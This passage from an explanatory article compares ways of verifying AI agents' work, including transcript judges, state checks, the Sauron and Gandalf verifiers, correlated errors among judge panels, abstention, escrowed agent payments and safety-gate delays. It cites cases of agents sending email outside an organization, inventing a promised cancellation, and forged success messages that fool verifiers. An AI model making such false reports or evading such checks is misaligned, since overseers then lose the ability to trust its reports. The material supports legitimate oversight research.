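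| The agent left Saturday's booking alone | Mostly, since it lists the agent's own writes | Yes, with a copy from before the run | No, it shows only the current status |
| The agent told the traveller the truth | Shows the message but not the facts | Shows the facts but not the message | Shows the facts but not the message |
| The refund arrived three days later | No | No | Yes, if the verifier looks again |

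A transcript can look harmless even when the result is harmful. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails a presentation to the group the user named. A judge that reads the transcript sees a routine internal email, but a verifier that looks up the group's members finds an address outside the organization. The agent also writes part of the transcript, so *Claw-Eval* (2026) adds logs kept by the services the agent used. For example, a hotel's server log could confirm that an agent opened the hotel's terms.

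A judge that works from the agent's transcript can also miss small errors on a crowded screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which is easy to miss in a screenshot. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people checked runs on 120 desktop tasks. A fixed rule that read each application's data agreed with them on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge that worked from the transcript agreed with them on 95. But the rule is not a model, so this comparison can't show how much the judge would have improved with the same data.

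### The same model with and without access

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They had models judge 516 runs on 155 tasks, first from the record alone and then with tools. For tasks on files, databases and office documents, they replayed each agent's actions to rebuild the final state for the judge to explore. For search tasks, the judge could browse the web.

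They report F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge passes). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), shown here out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, record only | GPT-5 mini, with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
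| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Overall | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access to the result improved both models' scores on every kind of task, by about 13 points overall. The gains on office documents are imprecise because there were only 24 to 42 runs of each type. In a smaller test of four other models, access usually helped too, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7 points on file tasks. A stronger model can also make up for missing access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools.

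A judge's F1 can rise even when its false-pass rate doesn't fall. On file tasks, access to the result cut DeepSeek's false-fail rate from 30% to 9%, but its false-pass rate stayed at about 49%. On deep search, its false-pass rate rose from 21% to 36%. Anyone using such a judge to catch failures would gain much less from access than the F1 suggests.

The judge usually had the evidence it needed. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks to misreading what a tool returned, and 37% to drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, and it left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed this, considered whether every copy should have moved, and passed the run as a defensible reading of the instruction. The benchmark's script marked the run as a failure. This disagreement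 was about what the instruction meant, so more access could not have settled it.

### How Sauron checks the result against the record

A verifier that has both the final state and the trajectory can check one against the other. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system from Scale AI that does this for rubrics with many criteria.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The rubric has 30 criteria, including these three:

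- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the report matches the account data.
- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total.

Sauron works through the rubric as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, with at most 12 in a group by default. It also writes a short guide to the run, which cannot count as evidence.
2. A separate investigator, also a model, handles each group, and the groups run in parallel. It searches the trajectory and the final state with queries that return limited amounts of text.
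3. For each fact it finds, the investigator submits a claim and the location of its source. Sauron fetches the source again. Code compares exact values, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the source.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict on each criterion. Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it, and keeps a receipt listing those claims.

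The investigator finds the $20,000 goal in the final data, so the first criterion is met. The report gives Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data in the trajectory shows $1,832.48, so the second criterion is unmet. The investigator uses the same account lookup to judge the third criterion met, because the lookup came before the report.

The limited queries are safer than the shortened digest that misled Im's gate, because the investigator can request more of the text. If the investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and flags them as lacking evidence.

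### Results on 100 personal-assistant episodes

The test used 100 runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 in a simulated environment of personal data. Two people graded every criterion with full access to the records, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Of the 2,586 criteria, 2,175 concerned the outcome and 411 the process, such as whether the agent used a required source. The agent failed to meet about 30% of the criteria.

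F1 here measures how well a verifier finds unmet criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier that marked everything unmet would score about 0.46. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verifier | Evidence | F1, all | F1, outcome | F1, process | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked unmet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
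| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Snapshots before and after | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files and trajectory | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |
| Autorubric | Final answer only | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 131 | 557 | $76 |

All five also saw the agent's final answer. Sauron leads Gandalf by 0.03 on outcome criteria and 0.07 on process criteria. The larger lead on process criteria fits the difference in evidence, since only Sauron of the two could search the trajectory. But Agent-as-a-Judge had both kinds of evidence and did barely better than marking every criterion unmet, so how a verifier uses its evidence matters too.

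Sauron cost about $3 per episode and Gandalf about $4. On ten episodes graded one at a time, Sauron took 17 minutes and Gandalf 71. With eight episodes graded at once, Sauron took 3.6 minutes and Gandalf 7.8. Sauron also worked well with a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reaching an F1 of 0.91 for $7.80 in total.

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 of Sauron's errors. In 48, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than people did. For example, it marked a criterion unmet because the agent gave a billing date as "May 22" without the required year. In all but three cases, the dispute was about what the criterion meant, not the facts. Better evidence had removed most factual errors, and the remaining disagreements were mostly of a kind that careful people also have.

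In a further test with 637 pairs of runs, the researchers introduced a fault into one run of each pair and left the other clean. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Without the trajectory, Gandalf detected 52% of the faults and raised false alarms on 43% of the clean runs. With the full trajectory, it detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

In one type of fault, similar to the hotel cancellation that never reached the record, the researchers deleted a value from the final data after a tool had reported it. Sauron and Archipelago separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly. Gandalf with the trajectory flagged slightly more clean runs than faulty ones, even though it had both the tool's report and the data that contradicted it. But the researchers invented these faults, and Sauron is explicitly instructed to compare the trajectory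 with the final state.

Without the trajectory, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15, although this test deliberately included many criteria about process. Removing the checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. Investigating every criterion separately cost 63% more and was slightly less accurate.

### When the trajectory is almost enough

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, reach a more favourable view of reading the trajectory. Their verifier, Gandalf, comes from Handshake AI Research and follows three principles:

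- **Reactive verification:** the model decides which files to open and which checks to run for each criterion.
- **Environment alignment:** the verifier works in the agent's environment, with the same files and software but without permission to change the agent's work.
- **Domain guidance:** written instructions explain conventions that the criteria leave out, such as which accounting figures should be negative.

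The main test covered 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria. Two bankers judged each criterion and agreed on 92.1% of them (κ = 0.82). A smaller test, OpenClaw, had 396 criteria on personal tasks such as managing a calendar. AutoRubric (the same system as Autorubric above) read the full trajectory, including every tool call and its output, but could not open the agent's files. The table shows the percentage of criteria each verifier got wrong, with Gemini 3 Flash as the model.

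| What the criterion checks | Banking: Gandalf | Banking: AutoRubric | OpenClaw: Gandalf | OpenClaw: AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single stated figure or fact | 4.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Required parts are present | 4.9 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Titles and labels | 9.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Calculated figures | 7.0 | 11.8 | – | – |
| Dates and sequence | 7.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Accounting conventions | 10.9 | 16.2 | – | – |
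| Disclosures and narrative | 10.3 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 17.2 |
| Values that must match across files | 15.4 | 14.1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Visual presentation | 16.1 | 17.0 | – | – |
| All criteria | 9.2 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

AutoRubric came close to the verifier that opened the files on single facts and required parts, because a tool call usually records the agent writing a value or adding a section. It did worse on calculations and accounting conventions, which often depend on how the parts of the finished spreadsheet fit together. Both verifiers struggled to match values across files, so opening the files did not solve every problem.

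On OpenClaw, AutoRubric's F1 was 0.934 and Gandalf's was 0.955. The two did not differ significantly in wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected criteria. Each pass through the tasks cost $1.43 with AutoRubric and $7.68 with Gandalf. A verifier may need only the trajectory when actions are simple and leave a clear record.

AutoRubric isn't always cheaper than Gandalf. On the banking tasks, it cost $80.92, compared with $9.81 for Gandalf, because it sent the whole trajectory to the model again for every criterion.

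The study provides less support for Gandalf's principles than for the system as a whole. Switching off the guidance, the special tools for market data and company filings, or both made no measurable difference to F1. Every version could still open the agent's files, and Dücker and colleagues did not test a version that followed a fixed sequence of checks. RewardKit, a similar verifier from another team, had almost the same F1 as Gandalf when it used the same model and evidence.

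### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Gandalf, AutoRubric, Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge on personal-assistant tasks, but they reported very different scores. One reason is that F1 depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A verifier that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.747 in OpenClaw, where 59.6% were unmet, and about 0.46 in Sauron's test. The adjusted column below applies each verifier's OpenClaw error rates to a test with Sauron's share of unmet criteria.

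| Verifier | F1 on OpenClaw | Adjusted F1 | F1 in Sauron's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AutoRubric | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Archipelago | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

After the adjustment, the studies' results for Gandalf agree, even though the studies used different models and agents. On OpenClaw, Gandalf could have opened a copy of the trajectory, which it couldn't do in Sauron's main test. Its OpenClaw instructions didn't point to that copy, so having access to it may have made little difference.

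The two evaluations of AutoRubric disagree because they gave it different evidence. It read the whole trajectory on OpenClaw, but only the request and the final answer in Sauron's main test. In Sanayei and colleagues' own fault test, giving AutoRubric the trajectory raised its detection rate from 51% to 84% and cut its false-alarm rate from 68% to 13%. Its score of 0.65, obtained without the trajectory, is therefore weak evidence about LLM judges that can read the whole trajectory.

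Archipelago's results probably differ because of what its snapshots contained. On OpenClaw, it compared files from before and after the run, but many of the agent's results were in messaging and calendar services. It wrongly rejected about half of the criteria that were met. Sanayei and colleagues saved the state of the whole environment as files, so the snapshots included the evidence. The gap for Agent-as-a-Judge is harder to explain. The choice of model is unlikely to be the reason, because Agent-as-a-Judge also scored low (0.54) with Gemini 3.7 Flash in Sauron's test.

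Each team found that its own verifier performed best, and both personal-assistant datasets are internal. An independent test would need to give all the verifiers the same evidence.

### Inspecting a result can change it

Inspecting a live environment risks changing it, which reading a transcript does not. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge can send a second model, the probe, to inspect the agent's live environment. The probe's instructions forbid it to complete or repair the task, but it operates the software to inspect it. Each new probe starts from the state the last one left, so the effect of an accidental click during one check could become evidence in the next.

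Gandalf avoids this by working on a copy of the files under a separate user account, with tools that cannot change the original data. Testers can set this up because they control the environment. A company whose agent books hotels cannot copy the hotel's system, so its verifier would need a read-only login, which an older system may not offer.

The result can also change before or after the verifier checks it. If the traveller phones the hotel and rebooks after the agent cancels, a later check will find an active booking and could wrongly fail the agent. An early check could pass a cancellation that ends up costing money because a fee appears overnight.

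The tests largely avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues excluded shopping and travel searches because prices and ratings change quickly, and they dropped office tasks whose final state varied. Gandalf's banking tools returned fixed data. Verifiers could therefore be less accurate on live services than these studies suggest. Saving a snapshot as soon as the agent stops would help, because comparing it with a later live check could show what had changed.

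### The verifier can repeat the agent's mistake

A verifier with live access may still be misled by the same page that misled the agent. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and queries the environment only if the result is still unclear. This saves work, but a forged success message like the one in the product-return test could look clear enough that the verifier never makes a query. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) uses screenshots only to check what should be visible, and uses tools to check application settings and hidden files. That approach would be more likely to catch the forgery, provided the tools read the order itself.

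If the agent and the verifier use the same model, both could misread the same evidence. Sauron's investigator and the model call that checks its claims also use the same model, so they may make the same errors even though they run separately.

Sanayei and colleagues did not systematically test whether verifiers favour agents from their own model family, but their published counts suggest they might. The agent was a Claude model, and Gandalf wrongly marked an average of 92 criteria as met when it used one of three Claude models, compared with 72 when it used one of five models from other companies. For Sauron, the averages were 49 and 44. These differences might only reflect how strict each model is. Testing agents from several companies, with verifier models from each of those companies, would separate the two explanations.

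## What can be done when verifiers disagree?

Suppose two LLM judges pass the run in which the agent cancelled the hotel booking despite the 80-euro fee, and a state check fails it. The state check is right, but a majority vote would pass the run. A team could instead repeat a check, require unanimity, rank the checks by the strength of their evidence, return "undetermined", ask a person, or let one verifier's result override the others. The best choice depends largely on whether the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

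### Repeating a check and taking votes

Asking the same verifier again helps only if its errors vary from one call to the next. Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of runs, so a majority vote over repeated calls could have corrected very few of its mistakes.

*trajectory-judge* tested repetition on customer-support runs with planted faults. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge tripled the cost and caught no more faults. The majority missed 42 of the 50 faults in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, such as the cancellation of a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. In 32 of the 42, the judge passed the run all three times, so no voting rule could have caught the fault. Failing every run flagged at least once would have caught the other ten, but with more false alarms. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that were correct would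 fall from 82% to 70%.

Several different verifiers can do better. If three verifiers are each right with probability p and make their errors independently, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three verifiers are each right with probability p = 0.8 and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. With five such verifiers, this rises to 94.2%. But if all the verifiers make identical errors, the majority stays at 80% however many there are.

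Real verifiers fall between these extremes. To measure where, mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two verifiers' marks. The effective number of raters is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent raters. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7.

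The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error, so it does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors overlap. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of systems through which agents hire and pay each other, show that the error rate of some panels never falls below ρ times a single rater's, however many raters are added. In one such panel, all raters return the same verdict with probability ρ and judge independently otherwise. If each rater is right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.6, the majority is right 83.8% of the time with three raters and 85.7% with five. No number of raters would raise this above 88%, which is less than three independent raters achieve.

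### How correlated are real models' errors?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

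Models from different companies do not necessarily make different errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Their main panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

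| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The six models in the two rows above | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

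The three leading models from different companies had the most strongly correlated errors, but they also formed the most accurate panel because each was rarely wrong. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate, despite having a far larger number of effective judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the mixed panel was right on 71.3%, while the three leading models' majority was right on 68.0%, below their individual average of 71%. A team therefore can't choose a panel by its error correlation alone.

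*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of several hundred models, reported that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

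But a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 votes, yet it outperformed every one of them. Without reference labels, a team also can't know which single judge is best, and a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. None of these four comparisons involved agent runs, so the correlations for verifiers of agents could be higher or lower.

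### How many fail votes should reject a run?

Instead of following the majority, a team can reject a run if any verifier fails it, or only if all of them do. The table shows the results of each rule for three verifiers, each with a false-pass rate and a false-fail rate of 20%. The last two columns use the panel described above, in which all the verdicts coincide 60% of the time and are independent otherwise.

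| Fail votes needed to reject | False-pass, independent | False-fail, independent | False-pass, shared errors | False-fail, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 48.8% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Two | 10.4% | 10.4% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.8% | 31.5% | 12.3% |

If the verifiers' errors are independent, requiring every verifier to pass a run almost eliminates false passes but rejects nearly half of the good runs. If the verifiers share errors, the same rule still rejects almost a third of the good runs and passes 12.3% of the bad ones.

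*HALLMARK* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in software that checks citations against three databases. Flagging a citation when any database lacked it caught 83.5% of the bad citations but also flagged 72.9% of the good ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked it caught just 25.1% of the bad ones but flagged only 4.9% of the good ones. Flagging it when a majority lacked it caught 41.7% of the bad ones and flagged 20.1% of the good ones.

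The rule also determines whether an additional verifier makes a panel stricter or more lenient. Sun and colleagues had models judge 120 existing answers, 72 of which fell below an acceptable standard according to human ratings. Qwen3.5 9B alone approved 19 of the 72. Requiring Gemma 4 E4B to approve as well reduced this to 17, but Gemma rejected none of the 19; it returned no usable verdict on the other two. When the researchers added a third model, the panel approved 13 bad answers under unanimity and 34 under majority voting. Under the majority rule, a lenient third model can supply the second vote that a bad answer needs.

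### Ranking checks by the strength of their evidence

Votes count equally even if one verifier has inspected the booking record and two have only read the agent's message. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two model verifiers on files of evidence about work on computer networks. The researchers planted one defect in each of 24 files, such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output from a device. Both models accepted all 24 defective files, while a fixed rule rejected them and accepted the six clean files.

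The researchers wrote the rule for those four types of defect, which gave it an advantage, and it might miss a fifth. But the result supports using a rule wherever a team can state exactly what would be wrong. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts its own tools and resources. The system uses checks of this kind where they exist, including database checks, executable tests and exact matches. Otherwise it can use a separate model as an evaluator, with its prompt and settings recorded.

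This ranking has to apply to each claim separately. A state check should overrule an LLM judge on whether the booking is cancelled, but it provides no evidence about whether the agent told the traveller the truth.

A team can also count sources of evidence instead of votes. Three judges that read the same confirmation message count as one source, and a query of the hotel's record counts as another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which this method blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling payments between agents, gives more weight to verifiers with stronger evidence and rates each verdict only as strong as its weakest evidence.

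### A third verdict: undetermined

If the verifier can't open the hotel's terms, neither "pass" nor "fail" describes what it knows. AgentBetta's verifier returns PASS, FAIL or INDETERMINATE, along with the evidence behind the verdict. After anything other than PASS, the system works as follows:

1. It looks for what was missing, such as a tool, a permission, some context or a larger budget.
2. It expands only that part of the agent's setup. If the agent lacks permission, the system can request it but cannot grant it.
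3. It runs the task again and verifies the new result.
4. If it cannot identify the problem or has no safe way to expand, it stops and reports the run as unsuccessful or blocked.

For the hotel request, this could mean letting the agent read the terms without giving it more power to cancel bookings. Step 3 is risky if the first run may already have changed something. Repeating a cancellation is usually harmless, but the system should check whether a payment went through before repeating it.

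Verifiers can also be undecided because they disagree. *VeriCUA*, which sends a second model to inspect the agent's live environment, abstains when the evidence does not show whether the task was done or when two decided verdicts conflict. It marks a requirement as unmet only after two matching findings. Raising that number makes the verdicts more precise but leaves more runs undecided.

The benefit of abstaining disappears if someone later counts every abstention as a fail, as VeriCUA's own pass-or-fail scoring does. The success rate then doesn't separate failed runs from runs that nobody could judge. A clearer report would give both the share of undecided runs and the error rates on the rest, because a verifier can look accurate by abstaining on every hard case.

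Some cases are left undecided for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In Sun and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 returned no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers because it ran out of its token budget on 38 and used the wrong format on one. Those cases should have been retried with a larger budget, which would have been cheaper than sending them to a person.

### Sending splits to a person

A split vote is an obvious reason to ask a person. If three independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time, a two-to-one majority is wrong in 20% of cases, so it is no better than a single verifier. A unanimous verdict is wrong in only 1.5%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general formula for the majority's error rate. For voters of this accuracy, with m as the margin between the two sides, it is

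q + (1 − 2q) / (1 + 4^m)

Here q is the part of the error that remains however large the vote margin is. If q is 5%, the error rate is 23% after a two-to-one vote and 6.4% after a unanimous one. Under these assumptions, human review is most useful for the closest votes.

This method can require a lot of human work, because three independent verifiers would split on 48% of runs. If the person always judged those runs correctly, only 0.8% of all runs would still have a wrong verdict. If the verifiers shared errors, as in the earlier table, they would split on only 19% of runs, but they would agree on a wrong verdict in 12.3%, and the person would never see those runs.

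Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. A team that sent every item the judges disagreed on to human reviewers would have to review 681 items and would still miss about 29 errors among the unanimous verdicts. It should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the unanimous cases. In Pham-Dinh and colleagues' audit, described earlier, such a sample revealed successful runs that both graders had marked as failures.

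Another option is to ask a person when a single judge reports low confidence, but a judge's stated confidence can be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge passed the reply with the invented subscription cancellation and reported a confidence of 0.92.

People disagree too. Im's two raters disagreed on 80 of 360 labels before they discussed them. Somebody must then have the final say, perhaps a senior reviewer or the person who gave the instruction. For the traveller's request, the traveller is the best authority on what "free" meant, but the hotel's records are better evidence of what it charged. If payment depends on the verdict, the parties should agree on who has the final say before work begins.

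### When a verdict releases money

Crapis and colleagues do this in ERC-8183, their draft standard for hiring agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job names one evaluator when the client creates it, and moves through these states:

| State | What has happened | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client has not yet locked any money | The client can fund or reject the job |
| Funded | The payment is in escrow | The provider can submit work, and the evaluator can reject the job |
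| Submitted | The provider has delivered the work | Only the evaluator can complete or reject the job |
| Completed | The provider has received the payment, minus any platform fee | Nobody |
| Rejected | The client has any escrowed money back | Nobody |
| Expired | The client has the money back | Nobody |

The draft recommends letting anyone trigger the refund once a funded or submitted job passes its deadline. Optional extensions can block other steps but not the refund. The standard has no "undetermined" verdict, so when an evaluator gives no verdict, the provider goes unpaid even if the work is good.

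Sun and colleagues used verdicts on 120 answers to settle escrowed payments. Fourteen models and two panels each judged every answer, which gave 1,920 settlements. When verdicts had to follow a strict format, 232 settlements expired without a decision. Extracting scores from badly formatted replies reduced this to 141. Of the 91 newly settled cases, 67 became payments, including 40 for answers below the human standard.

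Crapis and colleagues' draft also provides no way to appeal the evaluator's decision. In the public discussion of the draft, one of the designers argues that a provider can revise its work before submitting it, and that submission means "this is my best work." Hiring a different provider after a rejection would be a new agreement. Only the evaluator can decide after submission, so the client cannot take the money back early once it has received the work.

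A developer in the discussion tested an evaluator that had Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek check the same piece of work. Two of the models confirmed it and one rejected it for insufficient evidence. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the 0.700 threshold, so the evaluator refused the job.

The score appears to be the share of models that confirmed the work. If so, a threshold of 0.70 with three models requires unanimity, because two confirmations would score only 0.67. The developer's higher thresholds, 0.80 for medical or legal work and 0.90 where lives are at stake, would also require all three votes. The developer calls the thresholds "pragmatic starting points, not empirically calibrated." One model's lack of evidence was also enough to cause a final rejection. The developer later added a check that requires more confidence for a rejection than for a completion, because a rejection is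 final.

A software fault can have the same effect. In April 2026, an evaluator service misread the record of a test job and looked up an empty address. The lookup failed, so the service rejected the job as a precaution. After the developer fixed the fault, a second check also recommended rejection, so the first verdict probably did no harm. But if the second check had passed the work, the evaluator could not have reopened the job. Neither verdict showed whether the delivered work was good, because the service was scoring the provider's blockchain account on signs such as its balance and the regularity of its transactions.

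### Who should the evaluator be?

Crapis and colleagues leave the choice of evaluator open so that the standard stays small and can serve different kinds of jobs. The evaluator can be a program that checks a mathematical proof or combines several reviewers' verdicts, so the single evaluator address can represent a panel.

Critics in the discussion raise several objections:

- **The evaluator may go offline.** The operator of a reputation service suggests that evaluators post their verdicts to a contract, from which anyone could then trigger the payment or refund.
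- **The standard may fix too much.** A developer of another escrow system argues that final rejection is only one possible arrangement, and that a general standard should specify just the condition for releasing the money.
- **A wrong verdict has no remedy.** Another developer proposes deposits that providers lose if they fail, and a review by three people or programs in which two votes decide.

A two-of-three review helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Another participant's system already sends disputes to a panel of AI agents whose verdict no human can override. This settles every dispute, but if the agents all make the same mistake, it stands.

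Sun and colleagues examine whether deposits could keep evaluators honest. Suppose t evaluators must approve the work, each has deposited an amount b, and anyone who approves bad work loses the deposit with probability q. An attacker who would gain g from a false approval has no reason to bribe them if

b > g / (tq)

With two evaluators, a 50% chance of a penalty and 1,000 euros at stake, each deposit must exceed 1,000 euros. But if nobody can prove that an approval was wrong, as with many matters of judgement, the chance of a penalty is close to zero and no practical deposit is large enough. Deposits also don't protect against a message that misleads all the evaluators at once. If evaluators lose money for wrong approvals but not for wrong rejections, they have a reason to reject good work.

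For tasks with an exact answer, a program can check the work better. Sun and colleagues tested the escrow with documents whose digital fingerprints a computer could recalculate, and included evaluators that approved bad work or failed to respond. When evaluators decided without a check, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. Adding an exact check stopped the wrong payments, but 8 correct submissions still went unpaid because the evaluator had to run it. When the provider could run the same check, all 16 correct submissions were paid. The researchers chose the cases, so these counts don't estimate how often real evaluators fail.

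### Proof of authorisation and proof of delivery

A payment record can prove that a buyer authorised a purchase, but not that the seller delivered anything. If the traveller gives signed permission to spend up to 80 euros on a cancellation, the signature shows that the agent was allowed to pay the fee, but only the hotel's record can show whether the booking was cancelled.

Sun and colleagues apply this distinction to three payment systems for agents: Google's AP2, Coinbase's x402, and MPP from Tempo and Stripe. All three authorise payments, but none establishes that the work meets the agreed requirements. In tests of x402, they introduced two faults. Both left the seller unpaid for completed work when the service acted before the payment settled, and left the buyer charged without receiving the service when the buyer paid first. Having the buyer sign the exact request stopped the seller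 from substituting another item at the same price, but did not prevent either failure.

An evaluator's approval alone does not close this gap, because the same approval and payment can appear on the blockchain whether the work was good or bad. Public feedback is often no more informative. Sun and colleagues read 219 feedback documents about agents registered on Ethereum and, in the fields they searched, found none that identified a particular job. Two were linked to confirmed payments, but neither identified the work the buyer received.

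## How much time does checking add?

Repeating a check, asking several verifiers and sending split verdicts to a person all add delay. How much they add depends partly on when the check happens. A check on the finished outcome adds one delay, before the result is released, while a gate on proposed actions adds a delay at every step it covers, because the agent can't continue until it has a verdict. For the hotel request, an outcome check would delay only the message that the booking is cancelled, but a gate would delay the cancellation itself.

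### A formula for the delay

Suppose an agent takes N steps of a seconds each, and a gate makes C checks of c seconds each. After R of those checks, the gate rejects the proposal and the agent has to make another, which the gate also has to check. The run then takes

total time = N × a + C × c + R × (a + c)

Realistic values come from Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*. Safety Sentry is a small model that reads each proposed tool call and returns one of three verdicts: carry it out, ask the user, or refuse. The researchers timed it on 277 steps from 50 test cases. The agent, GPT-5.5, averaged 3.75 seconds per step and Safety Sentry averaged 1.57 seconds per check. For a run of 20 steps, that gives:

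| What the gate covers | Agent's planned steps | Planned checks | Repeats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 s | – | – | 75.0 s |
| Three writes | 75.0 s | 4.7 s | – | 79.7 s |
| Three writes, with one rejection | 75.0 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 85.0 s |
| Every step | 75.0 s | 31.4 s | – | 106.4 s |
| Every step, with two rejections | 75.0 s | 31.4 s | 10.6 s | 117.0 s |

Checking every step makes the run 42% longer, while checking only the three writes makes it 6% longer. But a single rejection takes more time than checking all three writes. A gate that checks few actions therefore adds little delay only if it seldom rejects valid ones, and Im's gates sometimes rejected valid actions several times in a row.

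### Checks on finished work

The formula also covers a check on the outcome, with C equal to 1. But this check usually takes longer, and a rejection can send the agent back to the beginning instead of back one step.

Most published timings are for gates and measure how long a model takes to return one verdict on one proposed action. A verdict on finished work may need many model calls. The Universal Verifier's ten stages would take about 80 seconds if each took 7.9 seconds, the typical time for one of the slower gate checks described below.

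The personal-assistant tests described earlier measured checking time more directly, at about 100 seconds per run for Sauron and 7 minutes for Gandalf. If the 20-step agent above had to wait 100 seconds for an outcome check, its result would arrive after 175 seconds. If the run failed the check and the agent started again, the second attempt and its check would bring the total to 350 seconds.

The delay from checking matters more to a customer waiting on one request than to a developer testing an agent overnight. The developer can grade many runs at once, but doing so wouldn't shorten the customer's wait.

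### Measured delays

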